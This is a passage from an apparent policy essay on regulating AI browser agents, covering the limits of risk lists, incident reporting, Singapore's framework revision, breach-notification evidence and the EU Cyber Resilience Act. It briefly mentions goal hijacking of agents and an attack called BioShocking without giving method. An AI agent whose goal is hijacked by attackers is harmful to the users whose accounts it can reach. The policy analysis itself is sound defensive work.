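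The list's headings are so broad that few failures could fall outside them, which makes its coverage less impressive than it sounds. A security team that read the heading "hijacked goals" in December 2025 would not have learned about BioShocking, or which accounts to keep away from the agent. The list was more useful as a set of questions, because a team that asked what an attacker could do with a hijacked goal would have had to check what the agent could access.

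Defenders of public rules reply that reporting and revision exist because nobody can list every risk in advance. When one company reports a risk it didn't expect, others can prepare for it. But this takes time, and even Singapore's quick revision took four months. If a new attack spreads in a week, a revised document will come too late for the first victims, though it may help many others.

Only limits already in place can protect the first victims of an unknown risk, so the agencies' advice on containment and reversibility helps them more than any list or report. Reporting is still necessary because a company can't know its limits are failing elsewhere unless someone tells it.

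### Missing evidence of effect

No published evidence seems to show that organisations following any of these documents have fewer or smaller losses from agents. Singapore's case studies show that some companies managed to apply the framework, but not what would have happened without it. The EU's high-risk duties haven't begun, so nobody can measure their effect before 2028.

Data breach notification laws offer some evidence that reporting duties can reduce harm. American states adopted these laws at different times, which let economists compare identity theft before and after each law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. But breach notices go to victims, who can then watch their accounts or cancel a card, whereas a confidential report about a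 browser agent goes to an authority, and its effect depends on what the authority does next.

The Cyber Resilience Act may provide the first useful data on agents. The Act requires the EU's cyber security agency to publish a report every two years, starting by September 2028, on trends in the notifications it receives. If the agency counts attacks on browser agents separately, researchers will be able to see how often criminals succeed and how quickly vendors respond.
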